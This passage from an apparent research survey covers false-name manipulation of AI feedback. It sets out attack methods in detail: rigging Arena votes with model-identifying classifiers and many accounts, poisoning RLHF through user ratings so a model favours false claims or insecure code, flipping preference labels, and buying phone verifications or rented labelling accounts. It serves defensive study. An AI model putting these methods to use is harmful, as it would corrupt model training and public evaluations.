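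The proof also assumes that the platform knows the probabilities and how many accounts the person controls, and that the person has had a separate experience for each account. The last assumption excludes copied judgements. Suppose a customer controls five of the six reviews but hired the plumber only once, and was satisfied. With payments based on a standard logarithmic score, this customer does best by submitting three positive reviews and two negative ones. That mixture implies an 84% chance that the sixth, honest review is positive, while four or five positive reviews imply 90%. The customer's real estimate is 87%, and 84% scores slightly better against it. This customer therefore earns more on average by inventing two complaints, even though the same payments make honesty the best choice for someone with five real experiences.

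Han and Tao (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, find the exact group size at which collusion becomes profitable under a version of the original peer prediction method. Smaller groups cannot benefit by abandoning honest reports. In one of their examples, 100 workers each see a "high" or "low" signal, and high signals are twice as common. With their numbers, a group that always reports "high" earns more than it would by reporting honestly once it has 28 members.

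Han and Tao assume that colluders agree on a plan before they see the items and can't exchange information afterwards. They suggest enforcing this with short deadlines, such as 30 seconds per answer. But a person with several accounts knows what each one has seen, and Han and Tao note that when colluders share such information, honest reporting stops being an equilibrium even for groups of a fixed size. Their thresholds therefore apply to a ring of separate workers and overstate the protection against one worker with several accounts. *It Takes Two* (2024), which designs peer prediction for people who verify blockchain transactions, also treats a group's earnings from pairings between members separately from its earnings from pairings with outsiders. It shows that collusion is strictly profitable under its mechanism when members share their beliefs.

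*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) has a more encouraging result for numerical reports. In the paper, a coalition adds the same amount to each of its sensor readings to inflate the final estimate. It loses some of its payment because its reports move away from everyone else's. This penalty shrinks as the coalition grows and disappears only when the coalition controls every sensor. The result assumes that the coalition starts from real readings, so it does not cover accounts that copy one reading. A campaigner might also accept a lower payment to change the estimate. Shnayder and colleagues state that peer prediction assumes participants care about their reports only because the reports affect their payments.

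*Carrot and Stick* (2024) designs payments specifically for comparisons. Its main guarantee is that truthful reporting is an equilibrium and pays at least as much as any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. This does not rule out a worker coordinating ten accounts with a private list among hundreds of honest accounts, because those ten would not be using the same strategy as the rest.

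*Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks* (2013) and *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (2020) solve a different problem. Their mechanisms pay people to pass a question through a network until it reaches someone who can answer it, and stop participants from adding fake accounts to the chain to collect extra referral fees. One good answer is enough in that setting, whereas a labelling platform buys several independent answers to the same question.

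### Paying for what the data add

A platform could instead pay contributors for how much their data improve the model. Shapley values are a common way to calculate this, but they reward copies. In an example from *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), two sellers each receive half of the payment, but one can raise that share to two thirds by selling the same data again under another name. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) found the same effect with a model that recognises handwritten digits. As one party added copies, its combined payment rose and the honest party's fell, but using a different measure of the data's value removed the gain.

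*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) identifies payment formulas that never reward copying, including the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every group of other contributors. However, a contributor can also divide data among several identities without copying any of it. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* proves that no rule can pay every submitted identity its exact Shapley value and also be false-name-proof. The proof uses two contributors whose data are worthless apart, so each receives half. If one contributor divides their data between two identities and all three pieces are needed, each identity receives a third, so that contributor collects two thirds.

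Charging for each identity limits this gain because each additional identity earns its owner less than the last. Suppose ten contributors share $1,000 and all their data are essential. If one of them adds identities, the second brings in an extra $82 and the eleventh an extra $24. If each extra identity costs $10, that contributor stops at 21 identities but by then collects 70% of the money.

The paper's solution groups submissions that are identical or very similar, keeps a representative of each group, and pays for groups instead of identities. In experiments with copies and near-copies, this reduced the manipulator's payoff from 1.74 times the honest level to 0.96 times. The method can't link identities that submit different examples, because that requires evidence about the accounts.

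This method suits prompts and written responses better than comparisons, because honest raters often submit identical labels for comparisons. The experiments test only the payments. If a developer trains the final model on the raw submissions, the copies still count several times, even if they earned nothing.

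## Experiments on manipulating leaderboards and user feedback

Several research groups have estimated how many dishonest votes it takes to change a leaderboard and how many dishonest ratings it takes to change a language model. They used copies of real vote logs or small models they trained themselves, so their figures show what an attacker could achieve under certain conditions but don't measure how often people attempt such attacks.

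### Moving a model up the leaderboard

Arena hid the models' names until a visitor had voted. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that this was weak protection, because models' wording is recognisable. Simple classifiers that looked only at which words a response contained could identify most target models with more than 95% accuracy. A company promoting its own model would find this even easier, since it knows how that model writes.

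The team worked with Arena's developers and simulated the attack offline, on a log of 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users. The simulated attacker submits a prompt, votes for the target model if the classifier recognises either response as coming from it, and otherwise leaves without voting. Every submitted prompt counts as an interaction, even if no vote follows. The last two columns of the table show the number of accounts needed if each is limited to 100 or 1,000 interactions.

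| Move | Votes | Interactions | Accounts at 100 each | Accounts at 1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 | 450 | 45 |
| Third to first | 1,668 | 110,000 | 1,100 | 110 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 | 2,060 | 206 |
| 129th (last) to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | 240 | 24 |
| 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 | 850 | 85 |

The attacker needs so many interactions because the site chooses which models appear in each battle. With 129 models, two in each battle, a given model appears in about 1.6% of battles, or roughly 700 of 45,000. The vote counts in the table match this figure, so they seem to exclude votes cast when the classifier mistakes another model for the target. If it makes that mistake in 5% of the other battles, the attacker also casts about 2,200 votes for the wrong models.

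Moving a model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. Pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125, because it already had 77,509 votes, about four times as many as its neighbours. The last-placed model had only 2,443, so each new vote counted for more. The number of votes needed also depends on how close the leaders are, as Huang, Shen and colleagues' work on dropping comparisons illustrates.

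### What the attack would cost

Huang, Nasr and colleagues put the total cost at

⌈N/m⌉ · c_account + N · c_action + c_detector,

where N is the number of actions the attacker needs, m is the most that one account may take, and the brackets mean rounding up. The other terms are the prices of an account, of an action and of building the classifier. The researchers estimate that the classifier costs at most $440. With no limits and free actions, one account is enough and the whole attack costs about that much.

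If an account costs $1, moving a model from second to first place costs $890 when each account is limited to 100 actions and $485 when the limit is 1,000. At $10 an account, the total under the 100-action limit is still only $4,940.

The number of accounts an attacker needs depends heavily on which actions the limit counts, and also on whether it resets. If the limit counts only votes, the attacker can abandon thousands of battles without using it up, and 696 votes at 100 per account take seven accounts, or 29 with the 2,200 false alarms added. If the limit resets daily and allows 100 interactions a day, 45,000 interactions take 450 account-days, which 15 accounts can supply in a month.

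The researchers suggest basing the limit on ordinary users' behavior, such as the median number of queries. Users in their log cast an average of 3.5 votes each. A lifetime limit of four interactions would force the attacker to use 11,250 accounts, but it would also shut out the most active honest voters. Requiring a login makes each account more expensive for the attacker, while most honest users already have the email address or phone number they need. The researchers warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous.

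### Votes on other models

The attacker in that simulation uses fewer than 2% of battles. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) designed an attacker that votes in every battle. The Bradley–Terry fit estimates all models' scores jointly, so a vote between two models can change the rank of a third.

Suppose model T is just behind model A, and each has been in 20,000 evenly matched battles. One more win for T raises its score by about 0.017 Elo points, and one more loss for A, against any opponent, lowers A's score by the same amount. If A leads by five points, about 290 votes of either kind will close the gap, so the attacker can use battles that include either model.

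Min and colleagues tested this on a log of about 1.7 million votes. On average, 20,000 dishonest votes raised the target by about ten places when the attacker used every battle, and by about four when it used only battles that included the target. They count every battle as a vote, so their 20,000 votes are comparable to the earlier study's 45,000 interactions, not its 696 votes. In one test, the target rose five or six places without appearing in any new battles. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place.

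In those runs, the attacker always knew which models had written the responses. The researchers then ran a smaller simulation, with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, in which the attacker had to use a classifier to identify the models. An attacker with the full vote log gained about five places on average, and one who knew only the published scores gained about three. Voting only for the target gained about two, even when the attacker recognized it every time.

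The classifier also identified the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time on prompts it had not seen in training. This weakens a defence proposed by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, rejecting or discounting repeated prompts. They estimated that each new prompt would cost the attacker about $2.20 in training data, or $99,000 for 45,000 interactions. An attacker whose classifier works on new prompts avoids most of that expense.

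### Testing for unusual voters

An operator can also look for accounts whose votes differ from everyone else's. Huang, Nasr and colleagues describe a statistical test with four steps.

1. Use past votes to estimate the probability that an ordinary user would make each of the account's n choices.
2. Multiply these probabilities to get L, the likelihood of the whole record, and calculate T = −2 ln L. A larger T means a stranger record.
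3. Simulate many ordinary users and calculate T for each.
4. Flag the account if fewer than 1% of the simulated users have a T at least as large.

Suppose an account votes in ten battles in which the favourite normally gets 80% of the votes. An ordinary user would choose the underdog about twice, which gives a T of 10.0. Choosing it six times gives a T of 21.1. About 0.6% of ordinary users would choose six or more underdogs and 3.3% five or more, so the test flags the account at six.

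The test only works on accounts that have cast several votes. In this example, two votes for underdogs have a probability of 4%, which is above the 1% threshold, so an account with only two votes can never fail. If someone spreads votes over many accounts, the operator therefore has little to test in each. With a 1% threshold, the test could also flag up to about 4,800 honest people among the 477,322 users in the log.

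In the researchers' simulations, the test could identify attackers who voted for their target and chose at random in other battles. Attackers who consulted the public ranking escaped it easily because they could vote like ordinary users in battles without the target. The target appears in only one or two of every hundred battles, so these attackers' voting records look almost normal. Min and colleagues also found that an attacker could usually escape the test by mixing in some normal votes, though this slightly weakened the effect on the ranking.

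The proposed remedy is for the operator to add random noise to each model's score before publishing it and keep the true scores private. The operator can then detect attackers who imitate the published scores by comparing how well the true and published scores explain an account's votes. More noise makes attackers easier to detect, but it also puts more models in the wrong order.

A rough calculation shows how much less accurate the noise can make the leaderboard. Suppose the noise moves the published gap between two equally good models by 20 Elo points. An imitator then picks one of them 53% of the time instead of 50%, and the operator needs about 2,800 votes on such pairs before the evidence for imitation reaches 100 to 1. If the noise moves the gap by 100 points, about 120 votes are enough. But if 129 models are spread evenly over 500 points, an error of 100 points moves a model past about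 25 others, and few people would consult a leaderboard that inaccurate.

Min and colleagues tried two other defences. One suspends accounts that make the same choice many times in a row. This removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, which always abstains when the target is missing, but it does not catch an attacker who varies the choice. The other discards votes that go against a strong favourite. Even the strictest version, which discards a vote if the existing scores gave the other model more than a 70% chance of winning, let the attacker gain six or seven places. That filter also damages honest data. If an underdog really wins 25% of its battles against a favourite, the filter discards all of those wins, and the remaining new votes make the favourite look unbeatable.

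None of these defences stops an attacker who hires many real people. Huang, Nasr and colleagues consider it almost infeasible to keep out an attacker with enough money, and aim only to make attacks more expensive.

### What Arena has reported

According to the same paper, Arena already had bot detection, voting limits and checks for suspicious voters before the collaboration. It also removed votes from battles in which a response mentioned a model's name. In January 2025 it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a commercial test for bots. The simulations do not include those measures, which would have made the simulated attacks harder.

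Arena stated in the paper that it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is evidence against crude attacks, but much weaker evidence against attacks that imitate ordinary voting, because the operator would be unlikely to notice them. The statement covers only the period up to January 2025.

Both teams told Arena about the weakness before publishing and cast no dishonest votes on the site. Min and colleagues did check their classifier on responses obtained through Arena from three models. It correctly identified between 22 and 30 of every 30, so recognising models on the real site seems feasible. Neither team tested whether dishonest votes would then have survived Arena's controls.

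### Ratings from an ordinary user

Someone who wants to change a chatbot's behavior rather than its leaderboard rank can rate its answers. Users choose the subject, so they don't have to wait for a particular pair of models to come up, but they can only rate what the model writes and cannot add their own text directly to the training data.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this restriction protects a model. The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, and the main results are for one called Zephyr. A typical training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 (10%) came from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset that stood in for honest feedback. The main training method, KTO, learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

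The researchers first gave the attacker privileged access, which let it write its own training examples. After training, the model chose the attacker's false statements on 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated them in 93% of open-ended answers. These figures are an upper limit and do not describe what a user could do.

The simulated user could only submit prompts and rate responses. It got the model to sometimes produce a false statement, then upvoted the false versions and downvoted the correct ones. The results varied widely with the subject and type of question.

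| What the attacker promoted | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented animals | 5% | 51% to 65% | little effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | little effect |
| Insecure program code | not reported | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice questions had two options, so a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time. A result of 51% therefore means that the model no longer favored the true answer, not that it had firmly adopted the false one. The false claims about animals and finance seldom appeared in answers to open-ended questions, which are what people normally ask a chatbot. In a preliminary run in which 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were dishonest, they appeared in 16% of these answers.

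The result for insecure code is more worrying. The model could already write the program both safely and unsafely, and the ratings only had to change which version it tended to write. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is easier than teaching a model something that contradicts what it has already learned. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only such scores would miss the problem.

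The researchers repeated the experiment on invented animals using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They describe the effect as comparable, but they reported false answer rates of only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended questions. The weakness may therefore extend beyond one training method, though its size clearly depends on which method is used. Commercial systems may also have safeguards that the experiment lacked.

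Outside the laboratory, user ratings probably contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, but the company did not describe an attack.

### Number or share of dishonest examples

A chatbot with millions of users collects far more than 2,000 ratings, so it matters whether an attacker needs a certain share of the data or only a certain number of examples. Hillel and colleagues found that the number mattered more. With false financial news, the effect became statistically significant at 100 dishonest examples. When these were mixed with 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34% before training.

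They think this happens because most honest feedback is about other subjects and so does not counteract the false claim. Suppose 200 dishonest ratings praise a false account of an obscure company, and a million honest ratings are about cooking, homework and travel. The dishonest ratings are then the only evidence about the company. If 20,000 honest users had also rated answers about it, the attacker's share would matter again, as in the Bradley–Terry fit for a single pair. Obscure subjects are therefore easier to attack than popular ones. However, the experiment did not test fewer than one dishonest example per 100 honest ones, which is a much larger share than one determined user would normally have.

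Theory gives a less definite answer. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, ask how many comparisons an attacker must add to make a model adopt a chosen behaviour. They assume that the attacker knows everything about the training process and can construct any comparison it likes. For a simple reward model whose scores are weighted sums of features, the number needed is at most about

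(λ‖ω‖² + 2n‖ω‖) / 0.28,

where n is the number of existing comparisons, ‖ω‖ measures how strong the attacker's preferred weights are, and λ is a training setting that keeps weights small. With λ and ‖ω‖ both equal to 1 and 1,800 honest comparisons, this comes to about 12,900.

The formula gives an upper limit, so it shows that 12,900 comparisons would be enough, not that fewer would fail. It therefore doesn't contradict the experiment, even though it grows with the size of the dataset. Nika and colleagues also prove a lower limit for DPO, but it falls as the honest dataset grows and eventually becomes uninformative, so their results don't show that a large dataset is safe. The attack in their proofs consists of many identical comparisons, which an operator could remove as duplicates, though other attacks may work as well.

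### What a limit per account would change

Hillel and colleagues did not test limits on how much feedback one account may contribute. If the number of dishonest examples matters more than their share of the data, such a limit should help a good deal against a person with one account. With a limit of ten ratings per training round, that person can supply only ten of the 200 dishonest examples, far fewer than the 100 at which the effect on financial news became significant.

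With a limit of ten interactions per account, one person needs 20 accounts to supply all 200. The limit therefore forces an attacker who could have used a single account to use false names, and how much it helps depends on what 20 accounts cost. The leaderboard attack would take 4,500 accounts under the same limit, because the attacker has to wait for the target to appear. User feedback needs stricter limits or more expensive accounts to get the same protection.

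Training on a random sample of ratings also helps. A developer that kept 1% of its ratings would keep about two of the attacker's 200. The attacker would have to submit 20,000 to get about 200 into the training data. But developers sometimes oversample rare signals, as Meta's team did with "Love" reactions.

Limiting each user's ratings per subject would restrict honest people less than an overall limit, because an enthusiastic user may rate 200 answers on many subjects, while an attacker has to concentrate on one. To enforce this limit, the developer would need a reliable way to sort conversations by subject.

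### Training that tolerates false labels

A developer can try to limit the effect of dishonest comparisons on training instead of keeping them out. This requires knowing how much harm one false label can cause. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies attackers who reverse labels in an existing dataset. Raters cannot change other people's labels, but a rater who deliberately picks the worse response has the same effect as an attacker who reverses an honest label.

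The analysis covers DPO for models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. Every comparison pushes the weights in some direction, and training stops when the pushes balance. Reversing a comparison's label changes its push by βv, where v is the difference between the two responses' features and β is a training setting. This change doesn't depend on the model's current weights, so an attacker can calculate it in advance.

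To make the model converge to a chosen behaviour, the attacker has to cancel G, the total push of the honest data away from that behaviour. If every response's feature vector has length at most 1, then v has length at most 2, and the attacker must reverse at least ‖G‖/(2β) labels. With ‖G‖ = 20 and β = 0.1, that is at least 100 labels.

The attacker needs more if the comparisons are varied, because their effects point in different directions. Let B be the largest change that one label can cause, and let μ measure how similar the directions of two changes can be, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for parallel. Yang and colleagues prove that no attack with K reversed labels can fully succeed if

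‖G‖² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)).

With B = 1 and 100 reversed labels, this rules out an attack if ‖G‖ is above 10 when μ is 0, above about 46 when μ is 0.2, and above 100 when μ is 1. A hundred nearly identical comparisons can push a model up to ten times as far as a hundred unrelated ones, which gives a platform another reason to assign items at random. Under random assignment, someone who controls 5% of the accounts can still reverse any of about 5% of the labels, but can't choose similar comparisons from the whole dataset.

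The experiments are small. In one, the researchers picked seven of 50 real comparisons, calculated the behaviour that reversing them would produce, and checked whether their algorithms could identify the seven. The algorithms found all of them, which confirms that the method works when a solution exists, but the experiment did not measure how many labels an attacker would have to reverse for a large language model.

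*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), by the same researchers, uses the calculation for defence. Because the length of v does not depend on which response won, a developer can work out how much harm each label could do without knowing whether it is honest. The method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons that could do the most harm and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

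After Trim-K removes K of N comparisons, an attacker who reversed K labels can shift the average push by at most Kδ/(N − K), where δ is the largest potential for harm among the remaining comparisons. Trim-K removes the comparisons in which the two responses differ most, so the developer also loses the honest judgements that are often the most useful.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 comparisons after reversing 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test and not an estimate of real attacks. They measured the distance between the resulting model and one trained on the honest labels. When the attack reversed the labels with the greatest potential for harm, Trim-K cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version cut it to 0.064. This is close to the best case for Trim-K, because the comparisons it removes are the ones the attacker changed. Trimming helped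 much less against an attack aimed at a particular behaviour. The distance was 0.130 with only a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, and 0.118 when trimming was added.

On three datasets, versions with the penalty did better than ordinary DPO when the attacker reversed 20% to 30% of the labels. With smaller attacks, the defence could do more harm than the attack. The proofs apply only to the simple models, although the researchers report preliminary tests on small neural networks.

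The developer must also choose K, and the guarantee fails if the attacker reverses more than K labels. A limit on comparisons per account helps only if the developer can also limit the number of false accounts, because an attacker who can create accounts for free can exceed any K. With at most 20 comparisons per account and at most 500 false accounts, K is 10,000, or about 6% of the 160,000 comparisons. Removing 10,000 comparisons may well do more harm than the attack would.

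## Proof of personhood and identity checks

To stop people from getting around limits per account, platforms check who opens one. Such a check can support four different claims:

- Presence: a human opened the account, not a program.
- Distinctness: this human has no other account.
- Attributes: this human has a stated property, such as living in Canada or holding a chemistry degree.
- Continuity: the human who passed the check is the one who does the rating.

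To prevent false names, an identity check must establish that each account belongs to a different person. A CAPTCHA shows only that a human is present. It also matters that each account stays with the person who opened it, since one person can take over accounts that several people opened honestly.

### What each check can show

| Check | Presence | Distinctness | Attributes | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
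| Email address | no | no | no | no |
| Code sent to a phone | weak | weak | country of the number | no |
| Identity document and selfie | at sign-up, if neither is fake | yes, if the operator looks for repeats | name, age, nationality | no |
| Biometric enrolment | at enrolment | yes, within one system | none | only if repeated |
| In-person vouching | yes | weak | whatever the voucher knows | no |

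An email address is very little evidence that an account belongs to a distinct person unless the operator is selective about who issued the address, as Tournesol is. Receiving a code by text message requires access to a phone number, but one person can own or rent several.

An operator that checks identity documents usually compares a selfie with the photo on the document. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, warn that AI tools can fake a selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and that attackers can also buy photos of real people holding up their passports. Some passports and national identity cards contain a chip with digitally signed data, which is much harder to fake. But even a genuine document can't show that someone hasn't already signed up unless the operator keeps a record of the documents it has seen. Someone who signs up once with a passport and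 once with a driving licence may still pass as two people.

Biometric enrolment compares a person's fingerprint, palm or iris with those of everyone already enrolled. This is more demanding than matching a selfie to one photo, because each extra comparison could produce a false match. With 18 million people enrolled, a system that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a billion would reject about 1.8% of honest newcomers as duplicates.

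In a vouching system, trusted members confirm that a newcomer is a real person, often after meeting them. They can be sure that the newcomer exists, but may not know whether a different circle of friends has vouched for the same person under another name.

All five checks normally take place at sign-up, so they don't verify that the same person keeps using the account. A platform can ask for a new selfie at random times, but the account's owner can take the selfie and then let someone else do the work.

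### What a phone check costs to pass

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the price of getting past a phone check on more than 500 platforms. Vendors use large banks of SIM cards to receive the codes that platforms send, then sell the codes to people who want accounts. The table gives average prices for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The last column shows the cost at those prices of 450 accounts, the number that moved a model from second to first place in the Arena simulation with 100 interactions per account.

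| Country of the number | Price per verification | 450 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $2,219 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $1,458 |
| United States | $0.26 | $117 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $45 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $36 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. A phone check is therefore stronger where the phone company has already checked the customer's identity. However, if a site accepts numbers from every country, an attacker can buy them in the cheapest one. If winning is worth $10,000, Wagman and Conitzer's voting rule makes a win certain at a lead of about 1,000 votes at the Japanese price and 62,500 at the Russian price.

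Cheap verifications often fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM, since many platforms block virtual numbers. If buyers also had to pay for failures, a 21% success rate would raise the price per successful American verification from $0.26 to $1.24. Laws can also cut off supply. After Russia banned registration by third parties, vendors stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling those from other countries.

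X's Community Notes, in which volunteers rate notes that add context to posts, requires a unique phone number from each contributor. According to Adler and colleagues, X says this is meant to prevent large numbers of fake accounts from submitting ratings. In the index, a phone verification for X costs 10 cents on average, so the requirement alone adds little protection, though Community Notes may have other defences.

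Accounts with a history sell for far more than a verification alone. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,253 accounts that sellers had listed on 11 marketplaces for a total of over $64 million. The average was about $1,700 per account, although a few very expensive accounts may have raised it. A rule that gives new accounts little influence therefore forces an attacker either to pay more for established accounts or to wait for new ones to age.

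### Rented accounts in data labelling

Labelling companies ask for much more than a phone number, but people still trade accounts. Outlier, owned by the training-data company Scale AI, hires people in many countries and pays according to local wages. An account registered in Spain therefore pays much more than one registered in Kenya, so even workers who want only one account have a reason to use somebody else's.

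AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how a trader tried to open an Outlier account in someone else's name. To join Outlier, a worker provides a name, an address, a phone number, and identity and tax information. The trader, who had a Kenyan phone number, requested these details from a journalist posing as a Spanish resident so that he could open an account in the journalist's assumed name. He connected through a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from a home in another country. A verification code arrived on the journalist's phone. Outlier then asked for photo ID, and the journalists ended the test there. The trader claimed to obtain ten accounts a day.

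The journalists also advertised for someone to work on an existing account in return for 40% of its earnings. Six people from Kenya replied. One said he already worked on a Canadian account whose owner let him keep 50%. Another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and he couldn't work out how it had found them.

Some of these claims may be false, because the traders also cheat one another. One seller asked for $70 for an Outlier account, demanded another $30 after the journalists had paid, then asked for $50 more, and never delivered anything. Another person offered access to an Indian account for $25. These are asking prices, and unlike the Cambridge figures they don't show what a working account costs. The trade appears to be widespread. Briefly's *AI training is booming* mentions at least 100 Facebook groups that offered real or fake labelling accounts, about 40 of which were later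 removed. Duffy's *‘Incredibly concerning’* describes a similar market in drivers' accounts, reporting that researchers found 80 Facebook groups trading accounts for Uber, DoorDash and Deliveroo.

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work, and that it also monitors behaviour and investigates suspicious accounts. It didn't directly say whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the tasks. The posts that AlgorithmWatch found also offered accounts at CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific, which the PRISM project used to recruit its participants. This suggests that research panels face the same problem, but the posts don't show how many panel accounts are used by someone other than the person who signed up.

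Rented accounts pass a distinctness check because each one belongs to a different person. A worker who rents three accounts, keeps half the pay from each and enters the same judgement through all three earns 1.5 times the normal rate for one judgement, and the copies appear to come from three verified people. The accounts also give the wrong attributes for the worker, so a developer who wants Canadian opinions may be buying Kenyan ones.

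Strict enforcement can lead workers to open more accounts. According to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, some keep several in case a platform suspends one. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker who compared pairs of model answers describes earning $20 to $30, losing the account for an unspecified policy breach, and never getting paid. A clear appeals process would reduce the need for a spare account.

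### One account per person without a name

A personhood credential is meant to show that its holder is a person who is present and distinct from other holders, and to reveal nothing else. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to use it to link a person's accounts at different services, even if the services and the issuer combine their records. They sketch one way to achieve this.

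1. The issuer checks that the applicant hasn't already received a credential. If it relies on passports, it notes that someone has used this passport number, but it doesn't record which credential that person received.
2. The applicant's phone creates a pair of matching keys. The private key stays on the phone, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys.
3. When the person opens an account, the phone proves to the service that it holds a private key matching some public key on the list. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a statement to be true without revealing anything more, so the service doesn't learn which key it is.
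4. The phone also computes a nullifier, a number that depends on the private key and the name of the service. The service can't work backwards from this number to the key.
5. The service stores the nullifier and refuses to open a second account with the same one.

The proof must also show that the phone computed the nullifier correctly, or people could invent a new one for each account. Suppose a rater's private key is k, and H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A voting site receives the nullifier H(k, voting site), and a labelling company receives H(k, labelling company). The rater's nullifier at the voting site is always the same, so the site can reject a second account. The labelling company's nullifier looks unrelated, so the two operators can't tell that they have a rater in common.

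A service can also allow each person a fixed number of uses. To permit ten ratings per person in March, it could accept each number from H(k, site, March, 1) to H(k, site, March, 10) once. It could then enforce the limit without knowing which ratings came from the same person. This would suit a developer that removes user IDs from feedback before training, but the developer could no longer examine one person's ratings together for suspicious patterns.

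The protection covers only the credential, so browser settings, network addresses and the content of a conversation can still connect a person's accounts. The service can verify that the phone contains a valid key, but not who is using the phone.

### Several issuers, lost keys and lent accounts

If a site accepts credentials from three issuers, one person can open three accounts. Adler and colleagues accept this because a single issuer would have too much power, and three accounts do far less harm than 100. But majority rule is still not false-name-proof under a limit of three. Conitzer's theorem for two options still applies, because its proof only requires that a voter can cast a second vote. If most people use one credential, an organised group whose members each use three can win a majority vote with just over a quarter of the raters.

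A site can reduce the overlap by choosing issuers that serve different people, such as residents of different states. Issuers that rely on the same document could also check with each other whether someone has already used it, but they would need a way to do this privately.

Lost credentials create a conflict between privacy and distinctness. An issuer that keeps no record of who received which key can't tell which one to cancel when somebody loses a phone. If it issues a replacement anyway, people can falsely claim to have lost their phones and end up with two credentials, but if it refuses, honest people lose access. Backup codes help those who keep them safe. Short-lived credentials also help, because the owner only has to wait for the next renewal. But if the renewed credential has a new key, it also produces a new nullifier, so a banned rater could return unrecognized unless the system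 carries over the old pseudonym.

Expiry and repeated checks also make it harder to sell a credential, since the buyer needs the original owner's help at every renewal. Adler and colleagues add that people lose more by selling their only credential than by selling one of many. This is a good argument about the credential itself but a weaker one about individual accounts, because someone who never rates chatbots can open an account on a voting site, hand over the password, and keep using the credential everywhere else. Services can't link their users, which protects privacy but also makes lending an account less risky, since a ban from the voting site won't affect the owner's accounts at a bank or a social network.

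### World ID and European wallets in late 2026

The best-known system of this kind is World ID, from a project that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. People enrol by letting a device called the Orb scan their irises. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* reports that an executive at Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, put the number of people scanned at 18 million, about 0.2% of the world's population. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* gives 450 million sign-ups, which is hard to reconcile with this. The lower figure is the relevant one for distinctness because it counts iris scans.

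World has faced bans or enforcement action in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea. Kenya's regulator found that the company had scanned people's irises without first assessing the risks to their data. It also objected to the company giving people cryptocurrency for enrolling, because consent has to be voluntary. Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another* reports that the company has since deleted the Kenyan data. A labelling company that made an iris scan a condition of paid work might face the same objection about consent.

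In June 2026, Tools for Humanity laid off staff and announced plans to shrink its presence in most markets and to charge apps that verify their users. It is concentrating on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Its announced partners include Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Shopify and Okta, none of which mainly collects judgements of AI models. In October, it launched tools for banks and for verifying AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). The latest version of World ID is also meant to let a service confirm that the same person remains present during a session, which would help with continuity. Adler and colleagues mention public input on the design of AI systems as a future use for personhood credentials.

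The European Union is building a digital identity wallet, an app based on official documents that will let people prove selected facts about themselves. Every member state must offer one by 24 December 2026, and certain private companies must accept them a year later, according to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026). In October, only Italy, Greece and Denmark said they could launch on time, as El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reported. In November, the European Commission's register listed no certified national wallet, and one industry executive thought certification could take until late 2027, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties*. By early December, a Latvian official expected practically no country to meet the deadline, as Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity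 wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported.

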